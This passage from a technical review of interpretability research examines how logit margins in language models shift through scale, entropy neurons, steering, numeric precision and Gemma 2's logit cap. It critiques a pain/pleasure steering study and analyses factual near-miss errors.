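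The neuron's activation depends on induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current text. Disabling one such head in layer 5 (42% of depth) lowered the activation considerably, and disabling two more in layers 5 and 6 (50%) lowered it further. An intervention in the middle of the model can therefore change every margin through a neuron in the last layer. Because of this link, *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons also help regulate copying from the context.

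Another group of last-layer neurons changes confidence without relying on the scale. Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. If such a neuron adds c times the log frequency, the margin between two tokens changes by

c · ln(frequency of A / frequency of B)

If a neuron shifts each token's logit by c times the natural log of the token's frequency, the margin between two tokens changes by 4.6c when the first is 100 times as common as the second, and by zero when they are equally common. Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron of this kind in the last layer of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers. It lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This brings the output closer to overall token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

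### Models without normalisation, and models after post-training

If entropy neurons work through the scale, they should stop working when the scale can't change. Baroni and colleagues tested this in the GPT-2 models they had retrained to work without normalisation, where a constant replaces s. In the original GPT-2 Medium, setting the top three entropy neurons to their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. Doing the same in the version without normalisation changed neither measurably, although the three neurons still had large weights and wrote to the effective null space. A model retrained for the same number of steps with its normalisation intact still showed the effect, but more weakly than the original.

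The arithmetic already suggested that the neurons would lose their influence, so the experiment mainly confirms that they have no other important route to the output. The retrained GPT-2 Medium was also more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Losing the effect of the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this. In GPT-2 Small, switching off the top three entropy neurons in the normally retrained model brought its entropy level with that of the version without normalisation, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

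Post-training also changes how confident a model is, and entropy neurons are an obvious possible cause. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of three models. In each version, the researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights, then picked the ten whose direct effects varied least across tokens.

| Base model | Post-trained version | Neurons in both top tens |
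|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruct | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Instruct | 9 |

The shared neurons also had very similar weights, and Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. Their evidence rules out the simplest explanation, that post-training creates a new set of these neurons or substantially changes the old ones. But they compared only weights, and a neuron with unchanged output weights could still be more active after post-training if earlier layers send it different inputs. Testing that would require measuring activations or removing the neurons in both versions.

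### Telling a change of scale from a change of preference

Suppose a change to a late layer lowers the margin of "yes" over "no" from 4 to 2. The change may have weakened the model's preference for "yes" over "no", or it may have doubled the scale, which halves every margin. The "yes"/"no" margin is 2 in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to tell them apart.

Steering can easily cause this confusion. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the state. If the vector is as long as the state, adding it after the last layer raises s by about 41% and cuts margins by about 29% on average, even though it is unrelated to the question. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six steering methods that treat the state's length differently, and concludes that steering changes both the state's direction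 and its length.

The most direct check is to freeze the final scale at its original value and measure the margin again. Say the intervention lowers d · h from 16 to 12 and raises s from 4 to 6:

- original margin: 16 / 4 = 4
- margin after the intervention: 12 / 6 = 2
- margin after the intervention with s frozen: 12 / 4 = 3

The change in the numerator multiplied the margin by 0.75, and the change in scale multiplied it by 0.67. We report factors because, with subtraction, the share assigned to each cause depends on which one the experimenter changes first. If the frozen margin stays at 4, the change in scale caused the whole fall.

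Experimenters can also compare token pairs that have nothing to do with the question, at the same position in the text:

| Pair | Margin before | After the scale doubles | After only the preference weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" / "no" | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "blue" / "seven" | −3.0 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| "cat" / "Tuesday" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A pure change of scale multiplies all margins by the same factor, so a plot of the new margins against the old ones is a straight line through the origin. The line bends in models that cap their logits, such as Gemma 2. It helps to include pairs of words with similar frequency, because a token frequency neuron would move the margin between a common word and a rare one, which could look like a change of preference.

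Ranks are worth reporting next to the margin because rescaling can't reorder tokens. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows this in models answering yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Dividing the saved logits by a higher temperature brought Gemma-31B's confidence closer to its accuracy, but all its answers, including the wrong ones, stayed the same.

Except in near-ties, if the top token changes, something other than the scale must have changed too. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) uses this to test whether a method of self-training does more than make a model more confident. It runs the model on the same 240 passages before and after training and compares the next-token logits. The best single rescaling factor was 1.104, but in seven passages the two versions had different top tokens, each leading by more than 0.125 logits. Training had therefore changed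 the ranking of some tokens as well as the scale.

The test can rule out a pure change of scale, but unchanged ranks don't confirm one, because a preference can weaken from 4 logits to 2 without any token overtaking another. An experimenter still needs the frozen scale or the unrelated pairs to show that only the scale moved.

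## Choosing between options tied to pain or pleasure in Gemma 2

A margin can move without a change of preference because its scale changes, because the effect is too small for the model's arithmetic to resolve, or because the margin is read at a place in the text where the model isn't giving its answer. The last two problems may have affected a February 2026 study of Gemma-2-9B-it, a post-trained Google model with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers. Two researchers gave the model a game in which some choices came with pain or pleasure, then tried to shift its choice by changing its internal states. The layers they call late, 14 and 15, are only 33% and 36% of the way through the model, and 26 more layers run after layer 15.

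### The game and the pleasure direction

The game comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* by Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024). They asked nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and score that many points. The models were also told that choosing 3 would bring pain or that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. As the stated intensity rose, several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, switched from maximising points to avoiding the pain or seeking the pleasure in at least one version of the game.

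In both versions, a player who gives up a point because of the pain or pleasure would naturally choose 2. The Gemma experimenters therefore measured the logit margin of "2" over "3" after the last token of the prompt. Before any intervention, the margin averaged 1.25, which corresponds to a 78% probability of "2" when only those two answers are considered.

They first trained simple classifiers to tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts by the model's internal state at the last token. The classifiers separated the two perfectly from layers 0 and 1 on. This says little about pain or pleasure as such, because the prompts contain different words. For comparison, the experimenters trained a classifier on word counts alone. It scored 0.26 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which they treat as 0.74 by reversing its answers. That is an odd result, since counting the words "pain" and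 "pleasure" should separate the prompts perfectly, so this baseline was probably faulty. (*Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which also builds on the game by Keeling and colleagues, goes beyond rewards and penalties that use these two words.)

To get the steering direction, the experimenters subtracted the average state over pain prompts from the average state over pleasure prompts. The prompts always pair pain with 3 and pleasure with 2, so the direction may also capture which number the prompt singles out, and adding it could favour "2" for that reason alone. Swapping the numbers in half of the prompts would distinguish the effect of the number from the effect of pleasure and pain.

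It is also unclear which way a true pleasure direction should move the margin. In a pleasure prompt, more pleasure makes option 2 more attractive, which would raise the margin. In a pain prompt, it might make option 3 less unpleasant, which would lower the margin. A rise in the average margin is therefore not clear evidence that the model weighs pleasure against points.

### What steering did

The experimenters scaled the direction to length 1, multiplied it by a strength between −200 and +200, and added it to the residual stream at the last token. At strengths from −2 to +2, the margin barely moved. The table shows the changes in the margin at −200 and +200 when they added the vector after each of six layers. The last column, calculated from their figures, is half the difference between the two changes. This removes any effect that is the same in both directions, such as a longer residual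 stream vector shrinking every margin.

| Layer | Depth | Change at +200 | Change at −200 | Part that depends on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | +0.13 | −1.50 | 0.81 |
| 11 | 26% | +0.81 | −1.31 | 1.06 |
| 12 | 29% | +0.63 | −0.88 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 31% | −0.69 | +0.56 | −0.63 |
| 14 | 33% | +1.19 | −1.03 | 1.11 |
| 15 | 36% | +0.94 | −1.56 | 1.25 |

At layer 15, positive steering raised the pair-normalised probability of "2" from 78% to 90%, while steering at full negative strength lowered it to 42%, making "3" slightly more likely than "2".

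The effect reversed at layer 13. The experimenters suggest that the model represents the distinction along different directions at different depths, so a direction computed from the states may not match the one that influences the choice. That is plausible, but a vector of length 200 may also push the state far outside its normal range, which would leave little reason to expect consistent results across layers. The experimenters raise this problem too, and recommend that future work express the strength as a multiple of how much the states normally vary along the direction. This would show how serious the problem is.

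Steering the attention output of layer 14 changed the margin most, by +2.00 and −2.19. The experimenters conclude that attention at this depth is an especially effective place to control the choice. But a layer adds its attention output to the residual stream, so a vector added to that output also ends up in the stream, provided the experimenters added it after Gemma 2 normalises the output. Steering the attention output at layer 14 then differs from steering the residual stream there only because the experimenters computed the two directions from different states and the layer's MLP processes just one of the vectors. The larger effect may simply come from a direction that moves the margin more at the same strength.

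A larger effect is not necessarily better evidence that a direction represents a concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined a method that trains a direction so that copying the state along it from another prompt changes the answer. When they applied it to the last layer's output, copying along the trained direction moved the margin a median of 2.34 times as far as copying the whole state, across 1,168 combinations of task and model. The whole state includes that direction, so the rest of the state must push the margin back. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Nobody trained the pleasure direction to have a large effect, but picking the strongest of several sites also favours large effects.

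### A control that has to work

As a check, the experimenters also steered layer 15 along the unembedding difference, u_2 − u_3. This raised the margin by 49.8 at strength +200 and lowered it by 59.2 at −200, about 40 to 50 times as much as steering along the pleasure direction changed it.

The reason is arithmetic. The margin is (u_2 − u_3) · norm(h), so adding a multiple of u_2 − u_3 to the last residual state adds a multiple of

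(u_2 − u_3) · (u_2 − u_3)

to the numerator, and this product is always positive. A vector added at layer 15 also stays in the residual stream to the end, so it has the same direct effect unless later layers cancel it. The margin should therefore rise in almost any transformer, even one that has never read a sentence about pain.

The control is still useful because it shows that the code adds vectors where it should and reads the right two logits. If the experimenters had mixed up the two tokens, reversed a sign, changed the wrong position or never applied the vector, the margin would have moved the wrong way or stayed still. But the control doesn't show how Gemma chooses or make the pleasure direction's smaller effect more meaningful. Random vectors of the same length would be a better comparison for judging that effect, since they show how far the margin moves when the direction has nothing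 to do with the task. A direction that separates prompts by something irrelevant, such as their wording, would be better still.

### Swapping and removing the same information

Steering tests whether an added vector can move the margin. To test whether the model relies on information already in its internal state, the experimenters replaced the last token's state after layer 15 with the average pleasure state or the average pain state. The margin stayed at 1.25 in every case. When they instead removed the state's component along the pleasure direction, the margin fell to 1.125.

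Exchanging one average state for the other did not measurably change the margin, even though the two states differ by exactly the pleasure direction at its natural length. This fits the flat response at small strengths and suggests that steering moved the margin only because the added vectors were so large.

The model could still take the pain or pleasure into account, because replacing the last token's state leaves the words "pain" and "pleasure" intact at earlier positions, where attention in the 26 remaining layers can use them. The experimenters also suspect that the information is spread over several places. They add that an average state is a poor replacement, and that a pain prompt and a pleasure prompt matched in wording and intensity would work better.

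They then looked at the 16 attention heads of layer 14. For each component, they measured the margin with that component set to its pleasure value and to its pain value, and took the difference. The table gives the margins as changes from 1.25:

| Replaced component | Change, pleasure value | Change, pain value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 or head 1 alone | none | none | none |
| Head 2 or head 3 alone | none | −0.063 | 0.063 |
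| Heads 1 to 3 together | none | none | none |
| All 16 heads | +0.125 | −0.063 | 0.188 |
| Whole attention output | +0.063 | none | 0.063 |

The experimenters read this as a small effect distributed over several heads, with heads 2 and 3 contributing most clearly, but the results are not very consistent. Heads 2 and 3 each have an effect of 0.063 and head 1 has none, yet replacing all three together gives zero. The last two rows should also be similar, because the 16 heads together produce the whole attention output, but one is three times the other. The results of removing heads are equally unclear, since the margin rose by 0.063 without head 2 and fell by 0.063 without all 16 heads.

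### Effects the size of one rounding step

A likely explanation is that these effects are too small for the number format to represent. The checks in the rest of this section use the experimenters' published figures and documentation for the model and software. The experimenters did not do these checks themselves.

Nearly all the reported margins are multiples of 1/16 (0.0625), allowing for rounding to three decimals. One margin, at layer 14, is a multiple of 1/32. Ordinary 32-bit numbers would usually give values such as 1.2371, but bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that saves memory, keeps only eight significant binary digits. The numbers it can represent are 1/16 apart between 8 and 16, and 1/8 apart between 16 and 32. If the logits lie in these ranges, any change in the margin for a single prompt must be at least one step. Averages over prompts can change by smaller amounts. For example,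 if the margin changes by 1/8 on one of two prompts and doesn't change on the other, the average changes by 1/16.

The paper doesn't state which number format the experiments used. TransformerLens, the library the experimenters used, loads models in 32-bit format by default, but its documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* suggests bfloat16 or another 16-bit format when memory runs out. Gemma 2 9B's weights alone take up about 37 GB in 32-bit format and half that in bfloat16. The standard example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* loads the model in bfloat16.

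If the experimenters did the same, the head effects of 0.063 may each be a single rounding step, and the 0.125 effect of removing the pleasure direction may be one or two steps. Rounding can turn a tiny change in a logit into a full step if the logit was close to a rounding boundary, and can hide a larger change if it wasn't. This would also explain why two heads seem to have an effect separately but not together. The steering effects of 1 to 2 logits are much larger than a rounding step.

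Recent work on running models in 16-bit formats has measured how far rounding alone can move a margin. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, first alone and then in a batch with 31 others. Batching changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and with limited precision the order affects the result. They recorded the change in the margin between the top two tokens at 32,640 positions:

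| Format | Smallest nonzero change | Change exceeded at 1 position in 1,000 | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0.00006 | 0 |

The smallest change in bfloat16 is the same size as the smallest effects in the Gemma study. About half of the positions didn't change at all, much as some heads seemed to have no effect. Repeating a run doesn't reveal the problem, because identical runs gave identical results. Changing the batch size doesn't always reveal it either. A related version of the model gave the same margins at all three batch sizes tested at 512 tokens, but more than half of the margins changed at 256 tokens.

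Different hardware has a similar effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of graphics processor. In bfloat16, switching between them moved the margin between the top two tokens by a median of 0.063. Where two processors first wrote different tokens, the median margin was 0.125. Only about 1% of positions had a margin under 0.1, but a long answer is likely to contain at least one such position. As a result, 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, produced different text on at least two of the processors.

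A single changed token can then change the rest of the answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" has a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another both have about 46.65% and "have" comes first. The logit margin fell from 0.125 to almost zero. Across 12 hardware and batch settings, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit format. Most of the risk lies at small margins, so the system in *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recomputes only the steps with a small margin. Recomputing these steps, 15% to 19% of the total, made two models' outputs fully repeatable.

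Rounding is very unlikely to turn a margin of 1.25 into a preference for "3", but it can easily produce a difference of 0.063 between two heads. Rerunning the head experiments in 32-bit format would settle whether the heads have any effect.

### The cap at 30

Gemma 2 also limits how large a margin can become. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report, the model passes each final logit z through the function

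30 · tanh(z / 30)

which keeps it between −30 and +30. No margin can therefore exceed 60. The library's source code, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, applies the cap before returning the logits, so the limit also holds for the margins in the study.

The control experiment came close to this limit. Steering along the unembedding difference took the margin to 51.1 in one direction and −57.9 in the other. The experimenters describe the response as approximately linear, and near zero the margin did change by about 0.41 per unit of strength. At a strength of 200, that rate would change the margin by 83, which is more than the cap allows. The final normalisation probably also flattened the curve, because the steered state grew longer as the strength increased.

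The cap also affects small margins, since it compresses large logits more than small ones. Two raw logits that differ by 5 have a capped margin of 4.95 if they are 5 and 0, but only 1.25 if they are 42 and 37. The capped margin is still the right one for probabilities, because the softmax uses the capped logits. But a component that changes the raw logits by the same amount in two prompts can change the capped margin four times as much in one as in the other, so its effects are hard to compare across prompts.

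Logits this large are normal for Gemma 2. In the tasks Tanyel and Ayvaz used, the raw logits of the two answers had a median size of 42. They used the angle between two vectors to predict the largest effect that any single direction could have on the margin. Their predictions were off by a median of 28% in Gemma 2, compared with 2% to 6% in models without a cap. When they removed only the cap, most of Gemma 2's difference from the other models disappeared.

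### Two probabilities for the same token

The experimenters also converted the logits into two probabilities of "2", its share when only "2" and "3" count and its share of the full vocabulary, and correlated each with the steering strength:

| Where they steered | Correlation, pair-normalised | Correlation, full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Attention, layer 14, head 2 | 0.88 | −0.23 |
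| Attention, layer 14, head 3 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Attention, layer 14, all heads | 0.69 | −0.15 |

The two probabilities are related by

full-vocabulary probability of "2" = pair-normalised probability × combined probability of "2" and "3"

The difference between the two correlations suggests that steering moved probability between the digits and the rest of the vocabulary, as well as between "2" and "3". If the combined probability of "2" and "3" had stayed constant, the two measures would have risen and fallen together and their correlations would have been equal. The experimenters instead conclude that steering mainly moved probability between the two digits, and that the other tokens only obscure this.

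A strong push in either direction might, for example, damage the model's processing and make both digits less likely. The next table takes the measured margins at layer 15 and assumes, purely for illustration, how much probability the two digits hold together:

| Strength | Margin | Pair-normalised "2" | "2" and "3" together (assumed) | Full-vocabulary "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | −0.31 | 42% | 40% | 17% |
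| 0 | 1.25 | 78% | 95% | 74% |
| +200 | 2.19 | 90% | 40% | 36% |

As the strength increases, the pair-normalised probability keeps rising (correlation 0.96), while the full-vocabulary probability rises and then falls (correlation 0.33).

Differences between prompts could also weaken the correlation. The experimenters had 38 readings at 19 strengths, so they may have used only two prompts, and "2" and "3" could be likely after one prompt and unlikely after the other. But that would not easily explain the negative correlations. Finding out what happened would require the combined probability of "2" and "3" at each strength, along with the model's top token.

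The experimenters prefer the pair-normalised probability because it isolates the choice they care about, and it is a reasonable measure for that purpose. But the share of "2" within the pair can rise while its overall probability falls, for example from 74% to 36%, so this measure alone doesn't show whether the model has become more likely to write "2".

### The margin and the sampled answers

Before the interventions, the experimenters let the model generate its own answers at temperature 1. At this temperature, the log odds of "2" against "3" among the samples should roughly match the margin at the point where the model answers. The last column of the table gives the margins calculated from the counts, with 95% bounds where one count is zero.

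| Condition | Samples | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Implied margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 50 | 0 | 50 | below −2.7 |
| Pain, intensity as a number | 500 | 494 | 0 | above 5.0 |
| Pain, intensity in words | 400 | 393 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Pleasure, intensity as a number | 500 | 486 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Pleasure, intensity in words | 400 | 1 | 397 | −6.0 |

In three of the four conditions with pain or pleasure, the model chose "2" in about 98% to 99% of usable answers. In the fourth, it chose "2" in 0.25%. None of these rates is close to the 78% that the measured margin implies.

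The most likely reason is that the experimenters read the margin at the wrong point. Gemma 2's chat format ends the prompt with a marker that opens the model's turn, and the reply starts after it. But the experimenters mention that the second-to-last token of their prompts was often the "3" in "1, 2, or 3." The last token would then be the full stop, so the prompt probably didn't have the chat format's ending. In that case, they measured which digit the model was most likely to produce straight after the user's sentence, where any digit would be unlikely.

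The answer may also start with something other than a digit. The experimenters allowed up to 64 tokens and accepted any reply with one clear choice, so the model could begin with a line break or a few words. Pooling the different tokens for each digit wouldn't solve this, since the digit would come later in the reply.

The margin of 1.25 could also be an average of prompts with margins near +5 and −6, without any of them being near 1.25. This seems less likely, because the lowest and highest margins in the patching experiment were both exactly 1.25, and the head experiments gave almost the same margin for pain and pleasure prompts. Rounding is far too small to explain a difference of several logits.

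The mismatch also affects what we can infer about behaviour from the steering results. If the model's margin when it answers is about 5, lowering it by 2.19, the largest drop from the pleasure direction, would still leave "2" with 94% of the pair's combined probability. Where the margin is −6, raising it by 2.00 would give "2" only about 2%. Steering might have different effects at the answer position, but the researchers didn't test this. They call their two probabilities behavioural, although both come from the logits at one fixed position. They leave a systematic test of text generated under steering to future work.

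They acknowledge most of the other limits. They tested one model on one kind of prompt and looked only at its first 16 layers. Several experiments used few prompts and had no uncertainty intervals. They also say that a shift in the margin need not change the model's choice, especially in open-ended text, and that none of their results show that the model feels pain or pleasure.

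## Factual questions where the right answer narrowly loses

The Gemma experimenters chose both tokens of their margin in advance. That wouldn't work well for factual errors, because a wrong answer to "In what city was she born?" can be any of thousands of cities. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) let the competing token vary from question to question. They also checked that the answers begin at the position where they measured the margin.

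The questions came from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each answered 500 questions. Five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters later did the same. Several base models put other text before the answer when given only the question, so every prompt began with three solved examples. With these examples, at least 96% of the fully correct replies from the first eight models began with a token that opens an accepted answer. The models answered 14% to 28% of the questions correctly, so there were many errors to study.

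### The margin over the strongest competitor

Let A be the first token of the listed answer. Let B be whichever other content token has the highest logit, where a content token is one that contains a letter or a digit. Then

selection margin = z_A − z_B

A positive margin means that A ranks first among content tokens. Ruscio and Thompson count a question as a failure if A doesn't rank first, which happened on 358 to 426 of the 500 questions, depending on the model.

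This margin, unlike one between two fixed tokens, determines which content token ranks first. But if an intervention lowers the logit of the original competitor, B, a third token may become the main competitor, so a gain over B doesn't guarantee that A wins.

The margin also counts only one wording of the right answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24.4% and "Mos", which opens a wrong answer, 31.2%, so the margin between the two tokens was −0.25. But all the accepted openings together had 50.1%, which makes the pooled margin +0.47. Similarly, going by the published counts, the model had answered correctly in 2% to 5% of the PopQA failures, but used a name with a different first token.

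Yeom and colleagues pooled the probability of the accepted openings and counted the wrong answers where the total was at least 20%. At that level, no single competitor can lead the pooled answer by more than 1.39 logits. Among post-trained models answering short questions, 16% of wrong answers met this condition in the smallest Qwen and Llama models, compared with 41% in Qwen2.5 72B and 47% in Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were near misses at the first token.

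### Decodable in the middle, beaten at the end

A right answer can lose at the output even though researchers can decode it from an earlier layer. To measure this, Ruscio and Thompson scored the right answer against wrong answers of the same kind, such as other cities if the question asks for a city, at layers between 40% and 90% of depth (layers 13 to 28 of a 32-layer model). An answer counts as decodable if its best score across these layers beats the best score of every wrong candidate. With wrong answers of other kinds, the right city could win just because the model represents that the answer is a city, which would raise the scores of all cities.

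They computed the scores in three ways, using the logit lens, a tuned reader and a probe. The tuned reader uses a linear formula to predict the last layer's state from the earlier one, then reads that prediction. The probe is a classifier trained to match states with the first tokens of right answers. They fitted the tuned reader and the probe on 1,500 other questions. As a control, they also trained a probe with a randomly chosen candidate as the right answer.

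| Reader | Failures with a decodable right answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2%–41.8% |
| Tuned reader | 33.3%–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2%–30.8% |
| Probe trained on random answers | 10.0%–14.9% |
| All three real readers agree | 9.8%–16.0% |

The trained probe beat its control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model. This is good evidence that the probe detected something real, but not necessarily knowledge of the individual fact. If some answers are right far more often than others, a probe trained on real answers can learn to prefer them, an advantage the control lacks because it is trained on random candidates. A stricter control would shuffle the real answers among the questions, which would preserve these frequencies. The control also tests only the probe, not the other two readers.

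The logit lens and the tuned reader agree better on how many failures are decodable than on which ones. Of the questions that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 36% to 59%. Whether a failure counts as decodable therefore depends on the reader, and Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a decodable answer as something the model believes.

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, reports a seemingly opposite result from a very different test. Depending on the model, 26.8% to 93.4% of correct answers were not among the ten highest-ranked tokens at any intermediate layer, and answers typically emerged only after 80% of the model's depth. A token can rank 400th in the whole vocabulary and still rank above every other city on a list, so an answer may be decodable in one study and absent from the top ten in the other.

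Behavioural experiments also suggest that models fail to produce facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts tested, yet a substantial share of their errors came from failing to recall them. More than 10% of the facts were available only when the models reasoned before answering.

Ruscio and Thompson tested whether the decodable information affects the output by removing the right answer's direction from the state at the layer where the logit lens detected the answer most strongly. The final margin between the answer and its competitor fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, compared with less than 0.1 when they removed a random direction. Some fall was to be expected, since the output step uses the same direction to compute the right answer's logit.

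### Raising the answer to the level of a success

The next experiment asks whether a failure would become a success if the model supported the right answer as strongly as it usually does when it gets a question right. The edit comes after the last layer and the final normalisation, so it can't change the scale. Write x for the normalised state and r_A for the length of A's unembedding vector u_A. The support for A is how far x extends along that vector:

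support for A = (u_A · x) / r_A

and A's logit is r_A times its support. The target T is the median support for the right answer among the model's successes. The edit moves x along u_A until the support equals T:

push = T − support for A

A's logit is then r_A × T, whatever it was before. But the push also raises other tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction. If c is the cosine similarity between u_A and u_B, B's logit rises by push × r_B × c. Subtracting A's new logit from B's gives the excess:

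excess = z_B + push × r_B × c − r_A × T

If the excess is positive, the competitor still wins. Here are four invented questions, with both vectors of length 1 (so that support equals the logit) and a target of 11:

| Question | A before | B before | Cosine | A after | B after | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.2 | 11 | 10.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 0.2 | 11 | 12.6 | +1.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 11.5 | +0.5 |
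| 4 | 10 | 12 | 0.2 | 11 | 12.2 | +1.2 |

The edit fixes only question 1. In question 3, the competitor starts with a lower logit than the target, but its vector is so similar to A's that the edit raises it above the target.

In the eight main models, the edit put the right token first in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures. Random vectors of the same length did so in 0.0% to 0.6%. Setting the competitor's support to its median among successes, without changing the answer's support, fixed only 2.6% to 7.6%. Most failures therefore seem to come from weak support for the right answer rather than from an unusually strong competitor.

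The excess was positive in 7.3% to 16.4% of failures, and the edit fixed none of those. Of the remaining failures, at most four per model stayed wrong, which can happen when there is a tie or a third token has the highest logit. The prediction is nearly perfect because the formula calculates the two logits in advance.

The random vectors are a weak control because they are nearly perpendicular to u_A and barely move A's logit. A stronger control would raise a wrong answer to the same target. That wrong answer would probably win about as often, since the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. The recovery rate also depends heavily on the target. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was 31.9% when the target was the 25th percentile of successes, 83.0% when it was the median and 96.5% when it was the 75th percentile.

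The small Qwen3 models gave lower figures:

| Qwen3 base model | Fixed by raising the answer | Positive excess | Fixed by also lowering the competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.0% | 50.7% | 67.3% |
| 1.7B | 56.9% | 42.8% | 67.6% |
| 4B | 75.1% | 24.4% | 83.8% |
| 8B | 73.2% | 26.3% | 77.6% |
| 14B | 85.4% | 14.3% | 91.5% |

In about half of the smallest model's failures, the competitor would stay ahead even if the right answer had typical support. The trend with size isn't perfectly smooth, as the 8B model did slightly worse than the 4B one.

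Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure that the logit lens could decode with one it couldn't, choosing pairs with similar initial margins. The edit fixed the decodable failure less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. Questions 1 and 4 in the invented example show how this can happen. Both start with a margin of −2, but A starts closer to the target in question 4, so it gets a smaller push and stays behind. The decodable failures in the study did need smaller pushes, so the result is at least partly a product of the fixed target and is weak evidence about how close the model was to answering.

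### A general lean towards common words

The selection margin can also be split according to what is specific to the question. Let x̄ be the average normalised state over all 500 questions. Then

selection margin = (u_A − u_B) · x̄ + (u_A − u_B) · (x − x̄)

The margin is the sum of two terms. The first is a baseline, the model's general bias towards one of the two tokens at this point in the prompt. The second is what this particular question adds. If the baseline is −1.5 and the question adds +1.0, the margin is −0.5, so the right answer loses even though the question term is positive.

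The baseline favoured the competitor, B, in 67% to 82% of failures, and by an average of 1.1 to 2.0 logits over all failures. Some bias towards B is expected, because B is by definition the other content token with the highest logit, and a high baseline makes a token more likely to be the highest. The baseline logits also correlated with how common each token is (0.50 to 0.57), much like the output of the token frequency neurons described earlier.

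Removing the direction associated with frequency changed the margin but seldom changed the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, it improved the right answer's margin by 1.07 logits more than a random change of the same size, yet it fixed only 2.2% of failures, against 2.0% for the random change. Across the eight models, it fixed 1.7% to 5.4% of failures. An average gain of one logit fixes few failures if most right answers trail by more than that, or if another token's logit also rises.

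### Copying from a wording that worked

The edits above require knowing the right answer. Support can come more naturally from the same model answering the same question in a different format. Ruscio and Thompson varied the layout and instruction, for example using "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". In each of the eight models, they found 18 to 45 cases in which one wording led to the right answer and another failed. They then copied internal states at the last token from the successful run into the failing one.

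The late band is the last quarter of the layers, starting at layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 12 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, counting from 0. For the control, the copied states came from a successful run on a different question.

| What they copied | Fixed, same question | Fixed, different question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state entering the late band | 55.6%–88.9% | 0%–12.0% |
| Late MLP outputs | 50.0%–90.0% | 0%–9.7% |
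| Late attention outputs | 24.4%–64.0% | 0%–35.5% |

The first two rows show that the copied states carry something specific to the fact. The third row is less clear, because in Llama-3.2-3B, late attention outputs fixed 35.5% of the failures whether they came from the same question or a different one. Perhaps the recipient's own attention outputs were lowering the right answer's margin, so almost any replacement helped, or the copied outputs carried information about the format. The difference from the control was statistically clear in only two of the eight models. The percentages are also rough because there are so few cases. In the smallest set, one case changes the result by 5.6 percentage points.

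The table probably doesn't show that the model retrieves the fact in its late MLPs, because copying outputs from earlier in the network also fixes many failures. Ruscio and Thompson copied the attention and MLP outputs of an equally large band of middle layers and let the late layers recompute their outputs. This fixed 38.9% to 74.2% of failures. It fixed more failures than copying the late MLPs did in the three Llama 3.2 models and Mistral, and fewer in the three Qwen2.5 models, by 17 to 45 percentage points. Even copying a band of early layers fixed 20.6% to 45.0%.

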